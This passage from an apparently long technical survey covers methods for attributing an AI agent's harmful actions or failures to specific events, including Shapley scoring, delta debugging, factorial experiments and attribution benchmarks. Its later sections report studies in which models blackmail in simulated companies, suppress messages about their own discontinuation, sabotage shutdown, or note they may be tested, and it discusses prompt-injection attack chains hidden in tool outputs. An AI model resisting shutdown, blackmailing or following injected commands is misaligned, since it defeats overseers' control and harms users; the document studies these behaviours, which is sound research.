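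*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) estimates responsibility from the logs alone. The method multiplies each agent's Shapley value by the estimated improvement if that agent had performed normally, then uses a causal graph learned from the logs to find the critical step. On a set of 184 human-annotated failures, it found the right step in 36.2 per cent of runs from automatically generated systems and 18.2 per cent from hand-built ones, compared with 25.5 and 7.0 per cent for the best prompted language models. But Ma and colleagues set aside only a tenth of the failures, about 18, for testing, so a few cases could account for much of the difference.

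A repair experiment gives better support. Ma and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise 50 failed runs and restarted each from the repaired step. The success rate rose from 15.4 to 37.8 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent for random changes. So the diagnoses often identified a useful place to intervene, though the experiment didn't test whether the shares of responsibility were right.

### Hundreds of actions by many agents

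In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for every action in three simulations to explain extreme events such as a surge in market volatility. They simulated an economy and a stock market with 10 agents each, and a social network with 20. The runs lasted 21 to 34 steps on average, so each contained roughly 270 to 410 actions. To remove an action, they replaced it with one that experts considered safe, such as keeping one's shares, and they replayed the actions they kept exactly as recorded.

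With 1,000 random orders, this takes about 270,000 to 410,000 simulations per run. That is feasible because every action is fixed in advance, so the simulator only has to update prices or opinions, without calling a language model. But fixing the actions also prevents the agents from reacting to the change. If one agent's sale caused nine others to panic and sell, the credit for those nine sales would go to the agents who made them rather than to the first agent.

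Tang and colleagues checked the scores by removing the ten highest-scoring actions. When the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, this reduced the risk measure by 45 per cent in the economy, 60 per cent in the market and 40 per cent in the social network, compared with 8, 1 and 15 per cent when random actions were removed. The scores were much less reliable for agents running on Qwen-Plus in the economy, where removing the top three actions raised the risk by 32 per cent. Here too, an average over many altered runs could be misleading about the recorded run.

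The simulations also differed in when the risk arose. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, actions in about the first 30 per cent of the run accounted for 90 per cent of the risk needed to count as an extreme event. In the market, the risk did not reach that level until just before the event.

### Effects through later agents and through the environment

A decision can lead to harm by changing what other agents do or by changing the world directly. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two routes. In its simulated hospital, an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. In one run the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had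 an estimated 82% chance of succeeding.

To measure the effect through later decisions, the calculation keeps the original treatment at step 10 but has the AI and the clinician then act as they would have after the override. The probability of success is then 0.374. The remaining 0.446 is the effect through the patient's condition.

This split depends on the order of the calculation, as incremental scoring does. Changing the patient's condition first, while keeping all later decisions as recorded, can give a different result, and it did in a second test environment. The difference comes from an interaction between the two routes. For example, a new treatment at step 13 might help only if the patient's condition had already improved.

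Shapley values then divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician. Measuring the effect through each of them separately doesn't work, because the two effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95 per cent across 8,728 alternative actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician might not be expected to foresee the AI's later responses. In that case, leaving out the AI's share would reduce the clinician's blame to 73.5 per cent of the total.

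These figures describe what would have happened in the same run with the same random draws. They require an assumption about how chance enters the model, which the recorded data can't confirm. Shah's continuations use fresh random draws instead, because random numbers are hard to match once two histories of text have diverged.

### Using shares as blame

The obvious use for such shares is to decide who should pay or change their behaviour. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that using them this way can discourage good conduct. It defines total blame as the gap between the best result a group of agents could have achieved and its actual result. For any subset of agents, *v* is the improvement possible if those agents switched to their best behaviour and the others did not change.

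A reasonable requirement, which they call performance monotonicity, is that an agent should not get more blame for behaviour that makes the group's result equally good or better. Shapley values violate it. Suppose the support agent is careless, and a second agent reviews its emails. The reviewer can let every email through or check every one, which prevents leaks but delays replies. The group's results, on a scale up to 10, are:

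| | Reviewer lets emails through | Reviewer checks every email |
|---|---|---|
| Careless support agent (actual) | 4 | 6 |
| Careful support agent | 10 | 7 |

When the support agent is careless, the reviewer's best response is to check every email, which improves the result from 4 to 6. But checking every email also raises the reviewer's Shapley blame from 1 to 1.5, because the calculation includes the case where the support agent is careful and the checks would waste 3 points. If the reviewer's operator had to pay in proportion to blame, it could save money by having the reviewer check less, even though more emails would leak.

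The 2021 paper proves that no formula can satisfy performance monotonicity and the efficiency, symmetry and dummy axioms all at once. Banzhaf values don't satisfy performance monotonicity either, and they can assign more blame in total than there is to divide.

One of the paper's test cases has four agents who all take the wrong action, and the group succeeds once enough of them switch. The definitions imply these totals, as a percentage of the actual loss:

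| Agents who must switch | Shapley | Banzhaf | Each agent changed alone | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 400% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 150% | 0% | 73% |
| 3 | 100% | 150% | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 7% |

Average participation, the paper's own proposal, takes the improvement that each possible group of agents could have made, splits it equally among the members who can ever make a difference, and averages over all groups. It never assigns too much blame in total, and it satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. However, it assigns very little blame when agents could have prevented the harm only by acting together.

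Shapley shares can divide a fixed bill, but they are a poor basis for penalties meant to improve behaviour. A better basis is how much each agent could have improved the result if it alone had acted differently, though these amounts won't add up to the loss. When the amount is zero for every agent, as in the last three rows, the remedy has to involve several agents at once.

Uncertainty about the agents' behaviour is another reason for caution. In the paper's simulations, Shapley blame based on estimated behaviour was typically too high for some agents. Using the lowest share consistent with the evidence avoided this but left more of the loss unassigned.

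### The cost of complete runs

Methods that let the agent act afresh need a very large number of runs. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the parts of a "skill", a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. These parts are inputs rather than decisions, but each test is also a complete agent run. The paper tested every combination of parts for three skills with 10, 9 and 11 parts, which gave 1,024, 512 and 2,048 versions. Testing each version on three tasks took 10,752 runs in total.

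Their approximate method tests at most 3*n*² versions of a skill with *n* parts, which is 300, 243 and 363 for these three. It chooses versions that differ by one part from several versions it has already tested, so each new result allows several comparisons. In a pilot with 99 versions, this gave 206 comparisons, while sampling random orders gave 130. The resulting Shapley values were closer to the exact ones than those from other approximations with the same budget. Liu and colleagues describe them as biased estimates that are mainly useful for ranking. They also warn that a part may score highly only because the whole procedure fails without it. An agent's decision to open a file could score highly for the same reason if every later step needs that file.

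For an average coding session of about 70 steps, with one decision at each, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Approach | Runs |
|---|---|
| All combinations of five suspected decisions, 100 continuations each | 3,200 |
| Redrawing each of 70 decisions, 100 continuations each | 7,000 |
| 3*n*² combinations, three runs each | 44,100 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders, 100 continuations per combination | 700,000 |

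Many of these runs start partway through the record, so they take less compute than a full session. A practical approach is to redraw each decision in turn, pick the five whose redrawing reduces the effect most, and test all 32 combinations of those five. This takes about 10,200 runs and estimates every interaction among the five. It can still miss a later mistake that an earlier one had already made redundant.

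## Confirming a suspected combination by controlled tests

Reading or searching a record usually leaves an investigator with a short list of suspected events. To test whether these events jointly caused the harmful action, the investigator can remove them in different combinations and see when the agent still takes the action. Delta debugging does this with few tests and returns one combination that is enough to produce the action. A factorial experiment tests every combination, which takes more runs but also shows how the events interact.

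### Delta debugging on the support agent

Programmers use delta debugging to shrink an input that crashes a program until only the parts needed for the crash remain. Zeller and Hildebrandt wrote its best-known algorithm, ddmin, which Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, apply to prompts for language models. For an agent's record, the steps are:

1. Divide the events into two pieces.
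2. Test each piece alone. If one of them still produces the action, discard everything else and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, delete one piece at a time and test what remains. If the action still occurs, discard that piece for good, divide the rest into one piece fewer than before (but at least two), and go back to step 2.
4. If no test produces the action, divide the events into twice as many pieces, or into single events if there are too few, and go back to step 2. Stop when every piece is already a single event.

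For the support agent, the search goes like this:

| Pieces | Each piece alone | With one piece deleted | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B, C} | no email | no email | A, B, C |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | no email | without A, no email; without B, email | A, C |
| {A}, {C} | no email | no email | A, C |

The search returns {A, C}, the standing instruction and the tool result. It omits B, the memory note, because it deleted B in the second round and never restores deleted events. If it had tried deleting C before B, it would have returned {A, B} instead. An operator who saw only {A, C} wouldn't know that correcting the tool's data isn't enough to prevent the action.

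An operator who mainly wants to prevent another leak can instead use ddmin to look for a smaller set of events to delete. Deleting all three events stops the email, so ddmin starts there and searches for a smaller deletion that also stops it. It returns {A} or {B, C}, whichever it tries first, and either one works as a remedy.

### Finding the combinations that one search leaves out

The simplest way to find the other combinations is to restart the search several times with the events in random order. For the support agent, each restart is equally likely to return {A, B} or {A, C}, so five restarts have a 94 per cent chance of finding both. Restarts work less well when there are many combinations. In the earlier case with ten requirements, each met by either of two events, an investigator would need on average about 7,700 restarts to find all 1,024 minimal sufficient sets and about 29 to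 find all ten preventing sets.

Random restarts also can't show that the list is complete. A more systematic method is to delete one event from every combination found so far and check whether the action still happens. If it does, the record must contain another combination, and ddmin can find it among the remaining events. For example, after finding {A, C}, the investigator deletes C, sees the email go out anyway, and finds {A, B}. The only ways to break both combinations are to delete A or to delete both B and C. Either deletion stops the email, so the list is complete. The number of deletions to check can grow very quickly when there are many combinations.

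### What delta debugging assumes

These methods assume that adding events never stops the action. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption when introducing ddmin. The assumption fails when one event cancels another, as with the rule against sending records outside the company and the later exemption for partners. The agent sends the email when given only the exemption but not when given only the rule, so ddmin returns {exemption} and stops because only one event is left. This result suggests that the exemption produces the email by itself, but the agent would also send it with neither message present. Restarting the search doesn't help, because every restart makes the same assumption.

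The algorithm also assumes that repeating a test always gives the same result. Suppose the support agent leaks the table in 85 per cent of runs when a sufficient set is present and never otherwise. If each test is run once, there is about a 2 per cent chance that the agent leaks neither in the test without B nor in the test without C, even though a sufficient set is present in both. The search then returns all three events, as if each were necessary.

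Errors in the other direction, where the agent leaks without a sufficient set, do more damage because the search then discards events that mattered and never restores them. If the agent leaks in 2 per cent of such runs, a search with 100 of these tests has an 87 per cent chance of at least one stray leak. If each test is run ten times and must produce at least five leaks to count, the chance that stray leaks decide a test is less than one in a million, and the chance of missing a real combination is about one in 700. Repetition can't settle whether a history that leads to a leak about half the time counts as sufficient, so the investigator has to choose a threshold for such cases.

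### Refusals, worked examples and skill descriptions

Researchers have recently used ddmin on several kinds of language model input. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) uses it to look for the words that make models refuse harmless requests. For example, when a model refused to explain how to "kill a python process", the search isolated "kill", and the model answered once "terminate" replaced it. Across six models, the searches took an average of 10.6 model calls per prompt on one set of questions and 17.7 on another. Deleting one word at a time would have taken about as many calls, because the prompts averaged only about 8 and 18 words. The algorithm saves calls mainly when the input is long and most of it is irrelevant.

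Zhou and colleagues identify only one trigger per prompt and warn that it may not be the only cause of the refusal. In their repair experiment, rewriting only the trigger ended 86 per cent of the refusals on the shorter prompts but 52 per cent on the longer ones, where rewriting the whole prompt ended 64 per cent. They attribute the difference to other triggers left in the text, much as the memory note remains when an operator corrects only the tool's data.

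Alfageeh and colleagues shortened the worked examples in a prompt that teaches a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They accepted a deletion only if the model gave the correct output twice, and they treated unstable results as "unresolved". Across six models, each tested at two levels of randomness, they could delete 65 per cent of the characters on average, with a range of 38 to 87 per cent. Two matching outputs were weak evidence of stability, because in ten further runs at the higher level of randomness, only three of the six models reproduced the expected output every time.

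They also gave each model the prompts that the others had shortened. With randomness set to zero, only 8 of the 30 pairings reproduced the full output exactly, and one model's prompt worked for none of the other five. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a minimal set found with a substitute model is also sufficient for the agent that caused the harm.

Gao and colleagues applied ddmin to the short descriptions that agents use to decide which skill to load. To speed up the search, they had a language model choose among six skills instead of running the real agent each time. ddmin shortened 171 existing descriptions by an average of 56.5 per cent. They then tested shortened descriptions for 600 skills with the real agent. Many of these skills had first needed a newly written description. Of the 536 skills that the agent could load from their full descriptions, 252 still worked with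 the shortened ones. Another 245 needed some of the deleted text back, and 39 needed the full description. So in 53 per cent of cases, ddmin had removed too much because the simulated test was too easy to pass. An investigator who uses re-scoring to save compute should likewise confirm the final set by re-running the agent.

### Factorial experiments and their sample sizes

If there are only a few suspects, an investigator can test all 2ᵏ combinations of *k* factors that are each present or absent. With *p* for the rate of harmful actions, and 1 or 0 for each factor's presence or absence, the interaction between two factors is again

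*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀.

A rate *p* estimated from *m* runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, which is about 1/(4*m*) when *p* is near one half. The variances for the four versions then add up to about 1/*m*, so the interaction has a standard error of about 1/√*m*. With 100 runs per version, the standard error is about 0.1 and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.2 in each direction, so an estimated interaction of 0.15 would be consistent with no interaction. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 in each direction takes about 1,540 runs per version, or more than 6,000 in total.

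Smaller samples are common. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) compares three ways of organising a group of AI agents under two alignment conditions, with 25 runs for each of the six combinations. If a yes-or-no outcome occurs about half the time, the estimate of an interaction between two factors would be uncertain by about 40 percentage points either way. The estimate of a single factor's average effect is twice as precise, so a study can easily show that two factors matter without being large enough to show whether they work together.

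Strong combinations are the easiest to confirm because fewer runs are needed when the rates are near 0 or 1. For example, if an agent leaks in 85 of 100 runs with both events and in none of the 300 runs of the other versions, the standard error is only about 0.04.

Adding factors also makes better use of each run. Five factors give 32 versions, and if each version is run 100 times, all 3,200 runs help to estimate every interaction. The interaction between two factors, averaged over the other three, then has a standard error of about 0.035. But there are 26 possible interactions among two or more factors, so one or two are likely to look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. Investigators should decide in advance which ones to test.

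### Goal conflict and the threat of replacement

Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment (June 2025) examined why models sometimes commit harmful acts such as blackmail in simulated companies. It varied whether the model's goal conflicted with what the humans wanted and whether the model faced replacement. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues note that goal conflicts and threats both increased harmful behaviour in Anthropic's tests and in their own.

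The follow-up covered 12 factors, 11 scenarios and 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one scenario, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. Some factors had up to eight settings, so testing every combination would have required over seven million versions of each scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues instead chose each factor's setting at random for every run and collected 628,653 runs. This measures single factors efficiently because each run provides information about all of them. When goal instructions and goal conflicts had clear effects, 92 per cent of those effects were increases in the rate of unwanted behaviour. Threats had less consistent effects.

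Despite its size, the study provides little evidence about combinations. Its statistical model adds the factors' effects on the log odds and includes no interactions. A single exploratory test looked for more misbehavior when the act would achieve its purpose and the model also had a goal, no oversight or certain reasoning instructions, but found no significant interaction. The researchers went no further because they expected interactions to be small, uncertain and likely to average out across models and scenarios. That is reasonable for a study of general tendencies, but an incident involves one model in one situation, where a large interaction would not average out. A goal and a conflict with that goal seem especially likely to interact, and someone could still test this with the public transcripts.

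### Resistance to being shut down

In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind examined a scenario from Palisade Research, which had reported models sabotaging their own shutdown. In the scenario, a model works through a series of maths problems. Partway through, it learns that asking for the next problem will shut it down before it can submit its answers. The researchers ran each of several versions 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

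| Maths task | Instruction about shutdown | Threat to wipe the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfinished | none | no | 7% |
| unfinished | must allow it | no | 84% |
| unfinished | takes priority over everything else | no | 100% |
| unfinished | takes priority over everything else | yes | 100% |
| finished | no priority stated | no | 100% |

The resistance apparently needed both an unfinished task and instructions that left the priority unclear. With either one removed, there were no cases in 1,000 runs, though the true rate could still be up to about 0.3 per cent. The clear instruction also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but they conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does.

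The design is less informative about the threat, because the researchers added it only to the version with clear instructions. A threat might have an effect only when the instructions leave the model room to choose. Testing that would require a version with both unclear instructions and the threat.

### Five components of an agent

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran a complete factorial experiment on five common additions to an agent's prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu measured performance rather than harm, but the design would be the same for harmful actions. The agent answered 100 encyclopedia questions with each of the 32 combinations, and was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its answers matched the correct ones. Liu tested two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

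| Model | Neither | Tool use | Reflection | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.047 | 0.284 | 0.050 | 0.212 | −0.075 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.101 | 0.369 | 0.079 | 0.441 | +0.094 |

Adding reflection to tool use lowered the smaller model's score by 0.072 and raised the larger model's by the same amount. If this holds up, a combination confirmed on one model may have the opposite effect on another, even within the same family.

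The complete design also shows that the interaction between tool use and reflection depends on a third component, structured reasoning. In the smaller model, the interaction was −0.075 without structured reasoning and +0.099 with it. A two-factor experiment would have measured only one of these values, depending on whether structured reasoning was present. Liu estimates the difference, which is the three-way interaction, at 0.175, with a wide confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.352.

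Further runs suggest that the interaction may be considerably smaller than first measured. Liu repeated some of the small model's combinations with ten random seeds, including the four combinations needed to calculate the part of the interaction that involves tools. That part averaged 0.045 over the ten seeds, compared with 0.126 in the original experiment. The larger model was run with only one seed, so the reversal between model sizes is also uncertain. Rewording the components substantially changed the ranking of the combinations, although tool use alone beat all five components together in each of three wordings.

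### When a new version changes more than one thing

A factorial experiment gives clearer evidence than a surrogate or a ranking because the investigator observes each combination directly. But it depends on the versions differing only in the intended factor. In Liu's experiment, the tool-use instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer. Agents without those instructions therefore lacked that command as well as their tools, which partly explains their very low scores. When the Google DeepMind researchers clarified the shutdown instruction, they also told the model to keep asking for the next problem. Clarified instructions written by Palisade worked less well than their own when they tested them, so "clear instructions" was not a single factor.

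A change can also give the model a good reason to act differently. In one scenario from Järviniemi and colleagues' study, a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase. Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. With the conflict, they often asked the user to confirm first, which counted as unwanted behaviour. When the researchers excluded this and three other ambiguous scenarios, the effect of goal conflict on the more capable models became much smaller.

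Models may also recognise an altered scenario as a test. The Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be being evaluated, and several of the 12 factors affected how often they did so. A threat of replacement could therefore change a model's behaviour partly by making the situation look staged. Using several wordings for each version helps separate a factor's effect from that of particular words, but it doesn't help if every wording looks artificial.

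Choosing a scenario because it produced harm creates another problem, which Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose an investigator tries 20 wordings of a scenario, runs each ten times and picks the one with the most leaks. If the true leak rate is 20 per cent for every wording, the chosen one will typically show four or five leaks. Ten new runs without the suspected event will show about two, even if the event has no effect. As with interactions picked from a long list, the investigator should compare these with only new runs of the chosen wording. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models when they adjusted their scenarios.

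Even with careful versions and large samples, an experiment can't identify a cause that the investigator didn't vary. For example, the support agent's instruction and memory note have an interaction of 1 when the tool result is missing but 0 when it is present. An investigator who suspects only those two and leaves the tool result in every version would therefore find no interaction. As a partial check, the investigator can repeat the experiment, deleting a different random group of the other events each time. If the interaction changes, the investigator should look for another cause among the deleted events.

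## How well the methods do on annotated agent trajectories

A controlled test can confirm a combination only if the investigator already suspects its events, so it matters how often the scoring methods pick out the right events. Researchers measure this on datasets of agent runs in which annotators have marked the event they consider responsible. Most datasets have one marked event per run, so they are better for testing whether a method finds individual candidate events than whether it finds combinations.

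### Finding the main cause

Chen and colleagues assembled 1,351 trajectories. The agent does something unsafe in 532, refuses to do so in 410, and carries out its user's task in 409. They re-scored the recorded behaviour with leave-one-out and incremental scoring, and counted how often each method ranked the annotated main cause first. The last column below shows how often the main cause came immediately before the behaviour, which is also the score a method would get by always naming the previous event.

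| What the agent did | Leave-one-out | Incremental | Always naming the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 54% | 34% | 36% |
| Refusal | 70% | 15% | 50% |
| User's task | 37% | 62% | 29% |

On unsafe actions, incremental scoring did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the events' content. Leave-one-out beat the rule by 18 percentage points, even though its score fell from 85 to 37 per cent when other events came between the main cause and the action.

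Incremental scoring did best when the agent carried out its user's task. This may be because the user's request is the first event to introduce the conversation's subject, which makes any later text on that subject more probable. The same effect would make the method do worse on refusals, where the main cause is often a malicious text that arrives later. For the user's tasks, always choosing the user's request would probably have beaten both methods, since that request is normally the annotated cause.

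### Recovering chains

Some of the unsafe runs also have annotated chains. An attack chain lists the events that spread a malicious influence, and an execution chain lists the events through which the agent carried out the unsafe action. Chen and colleagues measured what share of a chain's events were among a method's three highest-scoring events. The runs come from AgentDojo, where attackers hide commands in tool outputs, and from two parts of Agent3Sigma, called Stage and Canary. Attacks in Stage can develop over several turns, and agents in Canary use real tools.

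| Source and chain | Runs | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack | 30 | 23% | 0% |
| Stage, attack | 85 | 21% | 47% |
| Canary, attack | 12 | 29% | 63% |
| AgentDojo, execution | 94 | 80% | 42% |
| Stage, execution | 70 | 64% | 26% |
| Canary, execution | 50 | 90% | 66% |

Averaged over runs, leave-one-out found about 77 per cent of the events in execution chains but only 23 per cent of those in attack chains. Execution events often contain details that reappear in the final action, such as a file name, so deleting them makes the recorded wording less likely. Attack events tend to come earlier, and the agent's later reasoning may repeat their content. In an AgentDojo run of average length, picking three of the eight earlier events at random would find about 37 per cent of a chain, so leave-one-out may do worse than chance on AgentDojo's attack chains.

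In Canary, leave-one-out scored higher on execution chains than on main causes. Its mean average precision, which measures how high the right events rank, was 0.78 for execution chains, compared with 0.53 on the equivalent measure for main causes. Chen and colleagues conclude that chains are consistently harder to recover than main causes, but their results don't support this for leave-one-out on execution chains.

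The chains are also short, averaging about 1.5 events besides the main cause. A method can recover a chain by scoring each event highly on its own, without detecting that any event needed another.

### Different questions about one action

A³Bench, the benchmark in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, pairs each action with a question because different aspects of an action can have different sources. For example, when an airline's agent cancels a reservation, permission to cancel may come from the airline's policy and the reservation number from the customer's first message. Its 1,396 questions cover which policy an action rested on, where a detail came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, and what led to an unsafe action.

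Asking separate questions about an action helps with combinations because each question can address a different requirement of the action. For the support agent, the answer to "Why didn't it ask for confirmation?" is the standing instruction, and the memory note and the tool result are both answers to "Why did it trust the address?" But A³Bench allows only one annotated source per question, so its annotators would have to choose between the note and the tool result.

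The paper also introduces a method that doesn't need access to the model that acted. A small open model reads the history and chooses between the recorded action and an alternative that lacks the aspect in question, such as an action that doesn't use that reservation number. Let *J* be the model's preference for the recorded action, averaged over both orders of the two options. The method calculates the gradient of *J*, which shows how strongly *J* would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each token of the history. The token's weight is

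*w*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ × exp(*R*ᵢ/*τ*),

where *g*ᵢ is the size of the gradient for token *i*, *R*ᵢ is the token's similarity to the words of the question, and *τ* controls how much that similarity counts. An event's score is the sum of its tokens' weights divided by the square root of the number of tokens, which limits the advantage of long events.

The new method takes two readings of the history and one backward calculation, while leave-one-out takes an average of 41 readings. Across three small models, the new method ranked the annotated source first for 38 to 57 per cent of questions, leave-one-out for 32 to 45 per cent, and incremental scoring for 0 to 26 per cent. The comparison favours the new method because only it takes the question into account.

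The full system combines the three small models. If they agree on the source, it accepts their answer. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses from their top three candidates. On 1,041 questions set aside for testing, it found the source in 64.5 per cent of cases, compared with 60.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that read the whole record. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 61.2 to 67.8 and 57.3 to 63.6, overlap, and stronger models have since come out. The averages also hide large differences between types of question:

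| Question | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind an action | 86% | 54% |
| Origin of a detail | 37% | 68% |
| Effect of an earlier failure | 42% | 22% |
| Source of an unsafe action | 95% | 99% |

In 73 per cent of their errors about where a detail first appeared, the small models named a later step that repeated it. In one run, a tool result first supplied a customer's postcode, but the models named a later step that reused it. An operator who corrected only that later step would leave the original source in place.

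The gradient has two drawbacks for combinations. Like leave-one-out, it starts from the full history, so two redundant events may both score low. It also ignores whether a change would make the action more or less likely, so it could give high scores to both a rule against sending customer records and the exemption that cancels it, without showing that they have opposite effects.

Another result raises doubts about what the labels measure. On runs by the model Qwen3.5-9B, two Granite models matched the annotated sources better than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, although they would often have taken different actions. If the labels recorded what influenced Qwen3.5-9B, one would expect that model to match them best. They may instead record where information entered the conversation, which other models can trace too. Similarly, the paper defines a source as the basis for an action in the visible record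 and distinguishes this from causes inside the model.

### Finding the decisive step of a failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of failed tasks, introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents cooperate. A step is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the label names the earliest. The study's best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 per cent.

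*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures that records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Each label gives the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later checker should have caught a mistake, the label gives the step where the checker missed it. The best method found the right step in 30.3 per cent of cases using the records alone, and in 33.3 per cent when it could also replay parts of the run. Without the agents' inputs and the descriptions of the system, accuracy from the records alone fell to 17 per cent.

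These definitions give different answers when two mistakes combine:

| | Both mistakes needed | Either mistake enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | earlier mistake | earlier mistake |
| TraceElephant | later mistake | earlier mistake |

A Who&When label therefore can't show how the mistakes combined. TraceElephant's label depends on how they combined, but a reader can't tell from the label alone that there was a second mistake.

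Scores on the automatically generated systems in Who&When have since risen. Without knowing the task's correct answer, the best original method found the right step in 16.6 per cent of cases, less than the 19.1 per cent expected from random guessing. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 55.2 per cent under the same conditions. *BLADE* (2026) reports an average of 57.6 per cent over five sets of natural and artificially introduced failures.

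Some high scores come from regularities in how researchers built the benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on the failures they examined. In most of these, the agent had simply given up, and by convention the label marked the step where it did so. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that replay could verify, and on those the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone. Several published systems still clearly beat the best such rule on other data.

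Artificial errors can also be recognisable from their wording. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, creates failures by inserting an instruction that makes an agent err at a chosen step. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, giving it only one step's reasoning at a time. It found the faulty step in every run of one system and 95 per cent of runs of another. GPT-4.1, given whole runs, found it in 59 per cent of the first system's runs. Yet many of these errors should be recognisable only by comparing steps, as when an agent says a book is ready to be placed before it has found one.

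### Whether a failure has a single cause

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) let annotators mark as many steps as they wanted. Three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16 per cent, two marked 28 per cent and only one marked 56 per cent. So when one expert marked a step, another given expert had also marked it only about 48 per cent of the time.

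In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several reasonable explanations. In their example, two analysts disagree about whether an agent should have searched the web first or could start by writing code. This disagreement is about the right plan and doesn't show that two steps jointly caused the failure. When experts mark different steps, both steps may have been necessary, either may have been enough, or one expert may have been wrong. Ranking steps by votes, as In and colleagues do, can't distinguish these cases.

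Their results do support one of Chen and colleagues' reasons for not letting annotators mark an unordered set of causes, which was that they would agree less. But requiring a single cause doesn't remove disagreement. TraceElephant's annotators had to name one step, and their initial agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A³Bench's reviewers flagged 17.6 per cent of its questions because another source was also plausible, even though each question specified an aspect of the action. In both projects, the reviewers then discussed the difficult cases and settled on one answer. If the rejected answer was the other half of a redundant pair, the label doesn't record that.

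Chen and colleagues' other reason was that an unordered set would mix the event that most directly determined an action with events that passed on information or provided context. That is a fair objection to a plain list, but a main cause with a chain has a similar problem. If an annotator names the memory note as the main cause of the leak and puts the instruction and the tool result in the chain, the label is the same whether either assurance was enough or the agent needed all three events. Listing the minimal sufficient sets would distinguish these cases.

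Annotators can't reliably work out such sets by reading trajectories. In Chen and colleagues' collection, a language model helped write the labels, and a language model also checked whether they fitted the definitions. Who&When defines a decisive step by what would have happened if the step had been corrected, but its annotators judged this from the logs. A method can therefore lose points for a correct score. For example, if an annotator names the memory note as the main cause of the leak, leave-one-out gets no credit for scoring the note 0, even though deleting it would have changed nothing.

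Some newer work uses experiments instead. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives a diagnosis credit if changing the named step makes the replayed task succeed, but notes that an effective fix need not be the earliest cause. Bonagiri and colleagues found that 68 to 84 per cent of the steps their method flagged, depending on the benchmark, had a correction that changed the outcome. Both approaches test changes one step at a time, so they can miss redundant mistakes.

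Other studies exclude combinations. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces errors in agents' memory systems, concentrates on single faults and leaves joint attribution for later work. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) keeps only runs with a single error for its tests of failure attribution.

### What a benchmark for combinations would need

The existing scores give a rough idea of whether a shortlist would contain the right events. On A³Bench, the gradient method ranked the annotated source among its top five for 81 to 87 per cent of questions, depending on the small model, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for leave-one-out. If each event in a combination had an independent 85 per cent chance of being shortlisted, the shortlist would include both events in a pair 72 per cent of the time and all three in a triple 61 per cent of the time. The real figures could be much lower for redundant events, and even a complete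 shortlist doesn't show how its events combine.

To measure that, researchers could plant combinations in long records of ordinary agent runs. Shah has tested an artificial model in which two steps must both fail, and Wang and colleagues planted pairs of texts that worked together, but neither test used a long agent record. A suitable benchmark would include several patterns, with these correct answers:

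| Planted pattern | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal preventing sets |
|---|---|---|
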